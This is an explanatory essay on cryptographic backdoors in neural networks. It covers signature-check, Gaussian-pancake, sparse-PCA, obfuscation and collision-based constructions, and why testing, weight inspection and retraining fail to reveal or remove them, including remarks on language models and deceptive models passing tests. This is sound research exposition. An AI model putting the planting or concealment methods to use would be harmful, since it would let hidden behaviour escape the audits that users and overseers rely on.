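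For the same reason, the backdoored classifier scores as well as the clean one on the bank's held-out applications. Ordinary applications contain valid signatures with at most negligible probability, because otherwise someone could forge a signature by drawing applications at random.

A tester can't find a signature by gradually improving a guess, because the network treats a signature with one wrong bit the same as random bits. The partial or garbled triggers that helped Microsoft's scanner would therefore have no effect here.

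### Why past triggers do not help

An applicant who has bought an altered application from Snoogle can submit it again. But the signature covers the rest of the application, so changing the income or name makes the signature invalid. The applicant also can't use the altered application to alter a neighbour's. Goldwasser and colleagues call this non-replicability.

The definition of non-replicability compares two attackers who both receive the full backdoored model. One may also ask the key holder to turn inputs of its choice into triggers. Each attacker then tries to produce two nearby inputs that the model classifies differently, without reusing a trigger from the key holder as the altered input. The backdoor is non-replicable if access to the triggers improves the chance of success by only a negligible amount. The definition has to be comparative because clean classifiers often have adversarial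 examples too, which an attacker might find without using the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the signature backdoor meets this definition by showing that the attacker without triggers can make its own triggers on a copy of the model. It generates a new pair of keys, puts its own verification key into the copy and signs whatever inputs it likes. It then runs the other attacker's method on the copy. Except with negligible probability, the result won't contain a new valid signature, because that would be a forgery. The result must therefore exploit some ordinary weakness of the classifier, which the original model shares. So the real triggers gave the other attacker no useful advantage.

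Non-replicability is separate from undetectability. The 2022 backdoors that stay undetectable even to someone who reads all the weights are replicable, because one triggered input and its unaltered original together reveal the key.

### Does further training remove it?

The bank might train the classifier further on its own data and hope to damage any hidden circuit in the process. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly applies the update

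weights ← weights − η · ∇ℓ(weights)

where ℓ, the loss, measures the model's errors and η is a small step size. The gradient ∇ℓ records how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, so a weight that makes no difference to the loss doesn't move.

The signature check rejects every application the bank has. If the check ends in a unit that outputs exactly zero whenever it rejects, a small change to a weight inside the check has no effect on the model's output. Those weights then have zero gradient, so further training on the bank's data leaves them unchanged while it updates the rest of the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues say that most natural versions of the signature backdoor would survive gradient descent for this reason.

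They also prove more generally that any network N can be rewritten as a network N′ that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss function, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. N′ is one layer deeper than N and larger by only a constant factor. It consists of three copies of N and a final unit that takes a majority vote, outputting 1 if the three outputs add up to at least 3/2. Changing one weight inside a copy can alter only that copy's output, so the majority stays the same. The final unit is just as stable because the unaltered copies always agree. Their outputs add up to 0 or 3, and any threshold between those values gives the same result. A small change to any single weight therefore leaves the output of N′ unchanged, so every entry of the gradient is zero.

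This theorem is narrower than it may sound. A gradient measures the effect of changing one weight at a time, and the three copies protect against such single changes. Adding noise to all the weights could damage two copies at once and change the vote. The proof also uses neurons that output only 0 or 1. Networks made of such neurons already have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which is why people don't train them with ordinary gradient descent. A bank that tried to train N′ further would find that nothing changed, which ought to make it suspicious.

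Some ways of changing a model don't rely on gradients alone. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports that fine-tuning has little effect on ordinary backdoors if clean data doesn't activate the neurons responsible, because those neurons' gradients are close to zero. Removing some of the network's neurons first can make fine-tuning effective. Ngo and colleagues also use their signature check as a watermark to prove who owns a model. They point out that the watermark survives fine-tuning, because it is separate from the classifier's weights, but not distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers. Ordinary queries never contain a valid signature, so the new model can't learn the check from the answers.

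### What a reader of the weights can see

Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check from someone with white-box access, and they acknowledge that such a person may work out that the model has a backdoor. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, call the check easy to discover by inspecting the weights. The four-layer version might look more like a naturally trained network, but Goldwasser and colleagues couldn't prove that it would escape notice.

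Even so, finding the check doesn't give the reader a trigger, because the network contains the verification key but not the signing key. A reader could isolate the circuit, see that a valid signature would let an applicant choose the decision, and test any application for such a signature. But to produce an application that passes, the reader would still have to forge a signature. The earlier proof also covers this case, because the forger built the whole network from the verification key and could have shown every weight to the tester. With the checksum, however, reading the weights reveals the secret, so anyone who reads them can use the backdoor.

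Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, distinguishes between detecting a backdoor, eliciting the behaviour with a trigger, reconstructing the rule that determines which inputs are triggers, and removing the behaviour. Someone who finds the signature circuit has detected the backdoor and reconstructed its rule, but still can't elicit the behaviour.

### Backdoors that nobody can elicit

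In 2024 Draguns and colleagues built backdoors with this last property into transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They compiled cryptographic functions into modules of the network, writing the behaviour directly into its weights instead of training it in with examples. Eggen and colleagues describe these backdoors as *unelicitable*, meaning no polynomial-time method can find an input that activates them, even with full access to the weights. They add that the construction doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability. Kaneko draws the same distinction, listing the signature backdoor as undetectable with black-box access and the transformer backdoor as unelicitable with white-box access.

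A backdoor is undetectable if no one can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, and unelicitable if no one without the key can make the hidden behaviour appear. An owner who has been told that their model has an unelicitable backdoor still couldn't demonstrate the behaviour or collect examples of it.

An unelicitable backdoor would be a serious problem for people who investigate language models, because many of their methods depend on finding a trigger. It defeats manual testing and gradient-based searches as long as the underlying cryptography holds, and it leaves adversarial training with no examples of the behaviour to train against. Extracting memorised training data wouldn't help either, since a circuit written directly into the weights doesn't come from training examples. The result doesn't rule out methods that look for the circuit itself.

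### What passing a test can show

More testing helps against a backdoor with an ordinary rare trigger. If a random test input has probability ε of being a trigger, then m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that when one input in a thousand is a trigger, 2,996 tests are enough for a 95% chance of finding one, and 4,606 are enough for 99%. A trigger ten times rarer needs about ten times as many tests. By the same calculation, a 95% chance of finding a trigger for the 128-bit checksum would take about 10³⁹ tests.

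A trigger this rare in testing could still be common once the model is in use. Srivastava proves this with a model whose input has two parts, x and π, and which misbehaves when f(π) = x for a certain function f. Random pairs almost never meet this condition, but someone who holds the secret needed to reverse f can find a matching π for every x, and so make the model misbehave on every input after it has passed its tests. The proof assumes that the tester can't compute f, because otherwise the tester could choose π and calculate the matching x. The signature backdoor doesn't need this assumption, because knowing how to verify a signature doesn't help anyone forge one.

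A clean test record is therefore no evidence against such a backdoor, since a clean model and a backdoored one would produce the same record. An auditor who thought before testing that there was a 1% chance of a signature backdoor should still think so after the model has passed a billion tests. The tests are still evidence of how the model behaves for people without the signing key, because a valid signature almost never occurs by accident. If training could produce a deceptive model that waited for evidence as hard to fake as a signature before misbehaving, it would pass the same tests.

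## How can a backdoor be hidden from someone who can read every weight?

A reader of the weights can spot the signature check because a loan classifier has no ordinary reason to contain one. Snoogle therefore has to hide the backdoor in a part of the model that already looks meaningless. Some training procedures create such a part by drawing random numbers at the start and leaving them unchanged in the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that Snoogle could follow one of these procedures exactly, on the data the bank specified, and plant a backdoor just by drawing the random numbers dishonestly.

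### Random features

The procedure uses random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht published in 2007. It produces a network with a single hidden layer. Suppose an application is a list x of d numbers. Each unit of the hidden layer, called a feature, has its own list u of d random weights. The procedure draws every weight from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It also draws a random offset b between 0 and 1. The feature's value is

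φ(x) = cos(2π(u · x + b))

and the network's decision is

h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …)

Training adjusts only the output weights w₁, w₂ and so on. With enough random features, a weighted sum of cosines can approximate many complicated boundaries between good and bad applications, and the output weights are easy to find.

Most of the finished model is therefore a large table of random numbers. Because any value could have come up in any entry, a reader can only check whether the table as a whole looks like draws from a normal distribution, not whether a particular entry is correct.

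### Flipping every feature at once

A cosine changes sign when the angle inside it grows by π, or by 3π, 5π or any other odd multiple of π. Snoogle picks a secret list of numbers k, the backdoor key, and draws each u in such a way that u · k lands very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 2.5 or −7.5. To get a refused loan approved, the key holder adds k to the application. In every feature the angle then grows by 2π(u · k), which is almost exactly an odd multiple of π, so

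φ(x + k) = cos(2π(u · x + b) + 2π(u · k)) ≈ −φ(x)

For example, if u · x + b is 0.1, the feature's value is the cosine of 36 degrees, or about 0.81. If u · k is 2.5, the trigger raises the sum from 0.1 to 2.6, and the feature's value becomes about −0.81.

Since every feature changes sign, the weighted sum does too, and the decision reverses. This works for any output weights, even if the bank trains them with a method designed to resist adversarial examples. The key could fail only if an application is so close to the boundary that the small errors in u · k change the decision back. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the trained classifier leaves a small margin around the boundary, and make the errors smaller than that margin.

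### A stack of pancakes

The tampered weights still have to look random. They follow the normal distribution exactly in every direction perpendicular to k, but along k they bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers, which is why cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are 1 divided by the length of k apart. In the basic construction the key k has length 2√d, so with d = 100 the layers are 1/20 = 0.05 apart, and about 80 of them fit within two standard deviations of the mean.

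The evidence that nobody can feasibly detect the layers comes from a problem that Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced. It is a continuous version of learning with errors (LWE), a problem behind much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. In continuous learning with errors (CLWE), a tester receives many pairs (y, t), where y is a list of d standard normal numbers. Either every t is simply a random number between 0 and 1, or

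t = γ(y · s) + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction of length 1, γ is a known scale factor and e is a small random error. "Mod 1" means subtracting the whole-number part. If y · s is 0.37, γ is 20 and e is 0.01, for instance, the sum is 7.41 and t is 0.41. The tester has to decide which kind of pairs it has received.

Anyone who could detect pancakes could solve this problem. They would keep only the pairs in which t is very close to ½, discard the t's, and run the detector on the remaining y's. If the t's were random, these y's are ordinary lists of normally distributed numbers. If the t's came from the formula, γ(y · s) is close to a whole number plus a half for every remaining y, so the y's are pancakes with key k = γs.

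A tester could similarly take a batch of lists that are all normal or all pancakes, use them as the hidden weights, run the rest of the training procedure and pass the resulting classifier to a backdoor detector. If the detector worked, its output would reveal which kind of list the batch contained. An efficient detector, even one that needed full white-box access, would therefore give an efficient solution to CLWE.

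Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solution to CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is finding a grid point unusually close to the origin. The algorithm would work on every lattice, not just typical ones. Cryptographers widely believe that no such algorithm exists. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) describes further evidence that pancakes are hard to detect. If LWE is hard in a somewhat stronger sense, they stay hidden even when the layers are much further apart, with γ only slightly larger than the logarithm of d.

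### Why inspecting the weights fails

Spectral tests, a common way to look for backdoors, search for a direction in which a set of numbers varies more or less than it should. Poisoned training examples often create such a direction, but the pancakes do not. Although each layer is thin, there are many of them and their sizes follow the bell curve, so the variance along k is still almost exactly 1, just as a histogram with very narrow bars has nearly the same spread as the curve it approximates.

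A person who already had the key k could confirm it at once, because the average of cos(2π(u · k)) over all the features is about −1 in the backdoored model and about 0 in a clean one. But a near miss gives almost no hint of the key. In the example with d = 100, a guess that is off by one degree gives an average of about −0.09, and a guess that is off by two degrees gives one smaller than 0.0001 in size. Chance alone produces averages of around 0.007 in a model with 10,000 features, so a guess that is off by two degrees looks no better than any other. Covering every possible direction to within two degrees would take more than 10¹⁴⁰ guesses.

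This explains why blind search fails, but it doesn't rule out a cleverer method. Before anyone had connected the problem to lattices, researchers had shown that a broad family of methods, those that rely only on estimated averages, would need more than polynomial resources for closely related problems. The lattice result rules out every feasible method if the hardness assumption is right.

The key in the basic construction changes every number in an application, which could be conspicuous. Goldwasser and colleagues fix this by hiding a small pancake distribution inside a larger input. If the input has a million numbers, Snoogle could pick 100 positions at random, draw their weights from the pancake distribution, and draw the other weights honestly. A trigger then changes only those 100 numbers, by a total length of 20. Making the trigger less conspicuous in this way weakens the guarantee,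 because the proof now depends on a problem with 100 dimensions instead of a million.

Snoogle follows the training procedure exactly, so demanding a cryptographic proof of this wouldn't protect the bank unless the bank also supplied the random numbers or verified where they came from. Planting the backdoor doesn't seem to require special software. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* describes a complete version built with two standard Python libraries for scientific computing.

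### A version with more familiar units

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a construction for rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are much more common in neural networks than cosines. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so a feature is max(0, u · x). The classifier averages the features and approves the application if the average exceeds a threshold.

Here Snoogle picks a secret direction v that involves only a few input positions, and draws the u's with slightly more variance along v than in other directions. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds a multiple of v to the application. The values of u · x then spread out more, and since a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, the average rises. The key can only raise the average, so it can turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse.

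In this case the planted direction has extra variance, which a spectral test could detect with enough data. But with only about as many features as input positions, other directions also show extra variance by chance, and the planted one does not stand out. A search restricted to directions with only a few non-zero entries could find it, but there are far too many of those to try. Statisticians call this problem sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a proof that the backdoor is undetectable if another problem, planted clique, is hard. Planted clique is the problem of distinguishing a purely random network of acquaintances from one in which somebody has secretly made a small group all know each other.

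It is less clear how much the key helps. For an application of length 1, the average feature in a clean model is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Adding any list of length 2 at right angles to the application raises this to about 0.89, without the key. If the variance along v is twice the normal amount, adding 2v raises it to about 1.20. But a useful threshold has to be near 0.40, where ordinary applications fall, so a customer could get approved by adding almost any list of length 2.

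### Obfuscating the whole model

Both of these constructions need a layer of random weights that training doesn't change. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that they also apply only to networks with a single hidden layer. A more general approach would be to attach the signature check to any network and then scramble the result until nobody could understand it.

The tool for this is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but its workings can't feasibly be read. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* guarantees only that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no feasible test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues warned that this guarantee was not enough by itself to hide a backdoor. It doesn't cover a clean classifier and a backdoored one, because they give different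 outputs on triggers.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues get around this in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Their trainer converts a finished network into a circuit of logical operations, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator G, a function that stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long that no feasible test can distinguish from a truly random one. The trainer picks a secret seed s and stores G(s) in the circuit. The backdoor activates only when the low-order bits of an input contain both a seed that G turns into the stored string and a valid signature on the rest of the input.

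The proof replaces the backdoored circuit with a harmless one in two steps, neither of which anyone could notice:

1. Replace the stored string G(s) with a truly random string r of the same length. If a test could notice this change, it could also tell the generator's output from random strings, which contradicts the assumption about G.
2. Replace this circuit with the clean one, padded to the same size. A seed of 128 bits has 2¹²⁸ possible values and a string of 256 bits has 2²⁵⁶, so the chance that any seed at all produces r is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Otherwise nothing can activate the backdoor, both circuits compute the same function, and the promise of obfuscation applies.

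No feasible test can therefore distinguish the obfuscated backdoored circuit from the obfuscated clean one. The generator allows this by making the backdoor computationally indistinguishable from one that could never activate. The signature is needed only to make the backdoor non-replicable.

This construction works for networks of any depth, however they were trained, but only if the honest trainer obfuscates its models too. A bank that normally received readable networks would notice an obfuscated one, whether or not it had a backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, call it the "honest obfuscated pipeline", and argue that companies have reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting their designs and training data. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this makes the honest models contrived, and that indistinguishability obfuscation is far too inefficient to use in practice.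 Kalavasis and colleagues also describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

The method also extends to language models. A prompt has no low-order bits to hold the seed, so the key holder hides it in the wording. In one illustration, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. The obfuscated model contains two complete language models and switches from the normal one to the other when the hidden message produces the stored string. The proof assumes that a reliable way of hiding messages in prompts exists but doesn't construct one. This version leaves out the signature, so anyone who learned the seed could use it in other prompts.

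### Choosing the secret before the weights

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues published a statistically undetectable backdoor that works in deep networks and needs no obfuscation. As in the random-features backdoor, Snoogle tampers only with random numbers.

Their networks have the form F(x) = f(Ax). The input x is a list of n whole numbers, such as the brightness values of an image. The first layer, A, is a table of standard normal numbers with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. This layer compresses the input to m numbers and stays fixed during training. The design is reasonable because such random compression roughly preserves the distances between inputs. The later layers, f, can be trained freely as long as they never stretch or shrink distances too much, which means they can't compress the data again. Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at MIT, lists these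 conditions and adds that there is no hard limit on depth.

The backdoor is a secret list z of n entries, each 1 or −1. For an ordinary random table A, each of the m entries of Az is typically about √n in size. With Snoogle's table, all of them are extremely small. The key holder can add z to any input x, which changes every number in the input by 1. The first layer's output barely changes, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax, so the network gives nearly the same final output for two inputs it should treat as different.

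Finding such a z for a given table is extremely hard, so Snoogle picks z first. It then draws each row of A at random and adjusts it to fit z. Suppose z = (1, −1, 1, 1) and Snoogle draws the row (0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 0.8). Multiplying the row by z entry by entry and adding the results gives −0.2. To bring this to zero, Snoogle adds 0.05 times z to the row and gets (0.55, 1.15, −0.25, 0.85). Every entry has moved by only 0.05. The typical adjustment is smaller for longer rows, about 1/√n for a row of n entries, or 0.01 when n is 10,000. In the real construction, Snoogle draws a tiny random target for each row instead of aiming for zero.

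### Why the number of solutions matters

It might seem that this procedure produces exactly the same distribution of tables as honest sampling, since any normal table could have come out. But it favours some tables over others. Call z a solution for A if every entry of Az is at most κ√n in size, where κ is a very small number that Snoogle chooses. Let N(A) be the number of solutions for A. A table with many solutions can arise from many different choices of z, so the procedure produces it more often. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the relationship is exactly proportional:

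probability density of A with the backdoor = probability density of A without it × N(A) / (average of N)

If every table had the same number of solutions, the two distributions would be identical. Suppose instead that half of all tables had 90 solutions and half had 110. Honest sampling would produce the 110 kind 50% of the time and Snoogle's procedure would produce it 55% of the time. Even a perfect test would then have an advantage of only 0.05. In general the best possible advantage is

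½ × average of | N(A) / (average of N) − 1 |

so the task is to show that N(A) rarely strays far from its average. Its average is 2ⁿ, the number of possible lists z, times the probability that any given one is a solution, which is about (0.8κ)ᵐ. If κ is much smaller than 2^(−n/m), honest tables usually have no solutions at all, and a planted one would give the backdoor away to a tester with unlimited time. Snoogle therefore sets κ a little above this level, where a typical honest table has very many solutions.

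How much N(A) varies depends on whether different solutions tend to occur together. In ordinary cryptography the arithmetic is so regular that they hardly do, and in some schemes every instance has exactly the same number of solutions. Neural networks use ordinary decimal arithmetic, in which similar lists z give similar results, so they tend to be solutions together. But most of the variation comes from pairs of lists that are almost at right angles to each other, rather than from similar lists. Each of these pairs is only very weakly related, but there are enormously many of them.

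### How hidden and how strong

The calculation bounds the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models at about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This bound covers the whole model, not just the first layer, because the same training procedure produces everything after that layer in both cases.

The other bound concerns *backdoor strength*, which measures how much the key is worth. It is the smallest difference in outputs that any efficient attacker can achieve without the key, divided by the largest difference that the key holder ever gets. A strength of 1 or less would mean that the key gives no extra power. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the strength is at least about

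2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × D)

where D measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances.

With n = 10,000 and m = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors throughout, the distance is √(100/10,000) = 0.1, so even a tester with unlimited computing power would guess right at most 55% of the time. With D = 1, the strength is 2¹⁰⁰/1,000, or about 10²⁷. The entries of Az would be about 100 for a randomly chosen z, but are about 10⁻²⁸ for the key.

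Each added layer can weaken this guarantee. The networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to 0. With the usual factor of 0.01, each layer can make D up to 100 times larger, so ten layers could reduce the guaranteed strength from 10²⁷ to 10⁷. That is still very large, but only because the first layer compresses so heavily.

Compressing more improves both bounds, but at very different rates. Making n/m a hundred times larger raises the power of 2 from 2^100 to 2^10,000 but reduces the distance only from 0.1 to 0.01.

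### Why nobody else can find a collision

Because f doesn't shrink distances much, if an attacker found two different inputs with nearly equal outputs, their difference would be a list of whole numbers that A almost sends to zero. Finding such a list for a random table is as hard as worst-case lattice problems. The proof therefore needs a hardness assumption only to show that the key is valuable, not to bound detection.

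The lattice result applies to honest tables, but the attacker has a backdoored one. A distance of 0.1 is too large to extend the result to backdoored tables, since an attack that worked on 5% of them might in principle work on no honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore also bound the Rényi divergence, a stricter measure of difference. This bound guarantees that an attack that succeeds with probability p on backdoored tables succeeds on honest ones with probability of roughly p² or more. If p isn't negligible, neither is p², so the attack would break the lattice assumption.

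Honest networks of this type already contain collisions like Snoogle's. A typical honest table has a great many solutions, each of which would work as a key, but nobody can feasibly find one, including the honest trainer. The backdoor adds almost nothing to the model. It is a backdoor because Snoogle knows one of the collisions.

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a benign use for this. A company could prove that it had trained a model by revealing z and letting anyone check that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for a list of zeros.

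### A test that works slightly

The √(m/n) bound can't be improved much, because a simple test nearly reaches it. The test adds up the squares of all the entries of A. Adjusting the rows removes almost all of their component along z, which lowers the total slightly. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the expected total is 1,000,000 for an honest table and about 999,900 for a backdoored one. But the total normally varies by about 1,400 from one table to the next, so the test guesses right only about 51% of the time.

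That is useless to a bank with one model, but it would start to matter to a customer with about two thousand models of this size, each with its own backdoor. The test's advantage shrinks towards zero as n/m grows, but it isn't negligible. Because the test is also fast, the backdoor doesn't meet the 2022 definition of computational undetectability. The pancake backdoor meets that definition if lattice problems are hard, but a tester with unlimited computing power could find its layers.

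Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with a different criticism of the pancake backdoor. They report that its strength is less than 1, meaning that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than those made with the key. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their triggers required far smaller changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. The criticism doesn't affect the proof that the backdoor is undetectable, but it undermines Snoogle's business, since a customer could get a loan approved without paying for the key.

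### What happened in practice

Bogdanov and colleagues tried their construction on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and the network learned to place similar items close together. A simple classifier using the network's output was right about 89% of the time, versus at most about 84% for linear models. In one example, they used the key to visibly change a picture of an ankle boot. The network placed the changed picture much closer to the original than it placed another picture of an ankle boot.

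This shows that the key works, but the proofs establish little about a network of this size. With m = 256 and n = 784, the formula for the distance gives about 0.57, and the formula for the strength gives less than 1 even if D is 1. Bogdanov and colleagues present the demonstration only as a proof of concept and leave a precise estimate of the distance to later work.

They also tested how hard it is to find a planted solution, using tables with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows. The planted solutions gave Az a length of only about 2 or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best of three search methods got no lower than 0.03, roughly a hundred million times larger. A standard statistical test found nothing unusual about the rows of a backdoored table.

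These solutions are much smaller than the theory allows at this size, so an honest table would almost never contain one, and a tester with unlimited time could find them. Bogdanov and colleagues think such tables may still be computationally undetectable but haven't proved it. If a planted solution is too small, a standard lattice algorithm called LLL can find it, although in their tests with up to 50 columns LLL failed as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3).

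### What the key can make a model do

The pancake key reverses a classifier's decision, and the sparse PCA key pushes it towards approval. The obfuscated classifier gives whatever answer the key holder chooses. The 2026 key makes a network treat two distant inputs as nearly the same, rather than selecting an answer. This would let somebody alter every pixel of a photograph and have an image-matching system still accept it as the original.

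Each of these backdoors is a fixed rule that connects an input to an output. It encodes no goal or plan, and it doesn't represent what the output is for or whether training has ended. The key holder supplies the purpose and decides when to use the key. The obfuscated language model comes closest to an exception, because the second model inside it could pursue goals of its own. But those goals would have to come from that model's training. Kalavasis and colleagues take the second model as given and prove that its presence can be hidden.

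## Do the proofs cover networks in use, and do their assumptions still hold?

None of the white-box proofs covers language models as companies now build them. These models split text into tokens and look up each token's list of numbers in a large table. Dozens of layers then transform these lists, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts almost all of the weights, including the lookup table.

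### Which requirements fail

Both white-box constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues need a network with a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed during training. A language model has many layers, and training leaves no large block of random weights unchanged.

Both requirements are needed for the key to work, not for the backdoor to stay hidden. The proof that a working detector would solve the underlying hard problem holds for any efficient training procedure run after the random draws. Snoogle could therefore draw a language model's starting weights from the pancake distribution and train it as usual, and nobody could feasibly tell. But nobody has proved that the key would do anything useful after training had changed dozens of layers.

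Bogdanov and colleagues allow many layers, but they require a compressing first layer that stays random, later layers with bounded distortion, and inputs made of whole numbers from a limited range. Text is already discrete, and the lookup table resembles the required first layer, except that training changes it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token corresponds to a list of 50,000 entries, all zeros except for a single 1, and multiplying this list by the table compresses it to a few thousand numbers. The key would be useless even if the table stayed random, because adding it to a token's list changes all 50,000 entries by 1, and the resulting list doesn't stand for any token.

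Bounded distortion fails too, because it requires the later layers to keep different inputs apart, but a good language model gives almost the same answer to "What is the capital of France?" and "Name the French capital". Many models also rescale their activations to a standard size before the last layer, so activations that differ only in size produce the same output.

The obfuscation construction extends to language models only if honest trainers obfuscate their models too. Companies that publish their weights normally publish them unobfuscated. Companies that keep their weights secret give customers only black-box access, and a signature check is enough to hide a backdoor from those customers. The signature proof doesn't depend on how the network works inside, so its argument carries over to models in use.

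### Surviving further training

Further training may stop an undetectable backdoor from working, because it can change the weights that the key relies on. The training can't expose the backdoor, since a tester could have done the same training as part of a test.

In the earlier pancake example with 100 dimensions, the layers lie 0.05 apart along the key. Moving a feature's weights by 0.025 in that direction stops the key from flipping that feature. The weights are typically about 1 in size, so random changes of about 0.025 to each would remove almost all of the key's effect. Changes made by training aren't random, and they may be smaller or lie in other directions. If the bank retrains only the output weights, the key keeps working. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that signature backdoors survive gradient descent, but left the question open for the white-box ones.

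### Extensions to image networks

Two papers from May 2026 come closer to networks in use, though both concern image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* gives a way to backdoor pre-trained, multi-layer classifiers. It proves that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a copy of the clean one with a little random noise added. Eggen and colleagues tested backdoors in two standard kinds of image network against a range of defences. No defence removed the backdoors without making the model unusable, but the claim that these backdoors are undetectable is only a conjecture.

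Eggen and colleagues object to using noisy copies as the standard of comparison, because ordinary training wouldn't produce them. A defender might therefore treat the noise itself as suspicious, and the proof doesn't rule that out.

### How hard the problems must be

The proofs also rest on hardness assumptions, which come in different strengths. A problem has *polynomial hardness* if no polynomial-time algorithm solves it with more than negligible probability. It has *subexponential hardness* if, for some fixed c > 0, even algorithms that run for 2^(n^c) steps fail. For example, if c = ½ and n = 10,000, algorithms that run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps would have to fail.

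| Backdoor | What must be hard | Hardness needed |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Reversing some one-way function | Polynomial |
| Pancakes | Worst-case lattice problems, even for quantum computers | Polynomial |
| Random ReLU features | Planted clique, which implies that sparse PCA is hard | Polynomial |
| Secret chosen before the weights | Worst-case lattice problems, but only to make the key valuable | Polynomial |
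| Obfuscated network | Several problems behind indistinguishability obfuscation | Subexponential |

Computer scientists call an *algorithm* subexponential if the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than n, even if only slightly. A problem can therefore have a subexponential algorithm and still be subexponentially hard.

### What the refutation changed

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Computational Complexity gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as

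2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

where O(…) means "at most a constant times". The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c, and the hypothesis is false. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97 when n is a million and still about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the algorithm will never beat the standard method for solving such puzzles in practice.

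For large n, this running time also exceeds 2^(n^0.99), so 3-SAT itself could still be subexponentially hard, and it certainly could still have polynomial hardness.

The effect on other problems is often smaller. Any problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation may add many variables. The algorithm therefore does not improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, the best of which still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. The added variables also protect much of cryptography. Reversing a function with a 128-bit input might require a formula with thousands of variables, and then trying all 2¹²⁸ inputs would be quicker than running the new algorithm on the formula.

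Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis. Those proofs no longer support their conclusions, though the conclusions may still be true. None of the backdoor proofs assumed the hypothesis.

### One-way functions

The signature backdoor's assumption is weaker than the ones about lattices, because hard lattice problems would themselves provide a one-way function.

If P equalled NP, no one-way function would exist, and a tester could find pancakes efficiently. The statistically undetectable backdoor would stay hidden, but its key would give its holder no advantage, since anyone could find an equally good collision. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't bring this outcome much closer. In December 2026, Computational Complexity advised readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon.

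Particular one-way functions can fail even if the general assumption holds. In late October 2026, researchers in Bochum published a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, as kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. Many short digital signatures depend on this problem. A subexponential attack may still take more than polynomial time, and Snoogle could instead use signatures built from hash functions, which are longer.

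Some recent findings are still secret. In early December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said the NSA was referring to weaknesses their researchers had found, and as of 5 December there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, also describes the findings as unpublished and thinks "cracked" is the wrong word for them. Since the NSA recommended post-quantum schemes, many of which use lattices, the weaknesses are probably in older schemes, but outsiders can't check this.

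### Lattice problems

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, for certain problems on *structured* lattices. These lattices have algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. The most practical earlier attacks did not use those properties, but the new algorithm does.

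The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) assessed the results for other cryptographers. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. This grows faster than any polynomial but slower than 2^(n^c) for every c > 0, so these structured problems are not subexponentially hard for quantum computers, although they may still have polynomial hardness.

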